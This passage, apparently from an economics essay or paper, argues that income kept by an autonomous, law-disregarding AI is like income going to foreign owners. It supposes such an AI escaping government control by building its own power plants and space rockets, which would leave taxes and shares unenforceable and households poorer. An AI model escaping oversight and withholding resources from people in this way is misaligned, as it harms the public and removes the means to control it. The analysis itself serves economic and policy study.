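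An AI system that does not obey the law is harder still to deal with. Growiec and colleagues show that for a country's inhabitants, income that an autonomous AI keeps has the same effect as income that goes to foreign owners. A government can tax or take over a foreigner's factory, but it can do the same to an AI system only while the system depends on machines within the government's reach. During that time, officials could cut off its electricity or refuse to let it launch. Shares, royalties and windfall promises would all become unenforceable once the system could build its own power plants and rockets in space, and an AI with no interest in human welfare would have no reason to pay voluntarily. The tax in Chen's example would then raise nothing, and households would live on half of what they had before even though the economy was ten times as large.
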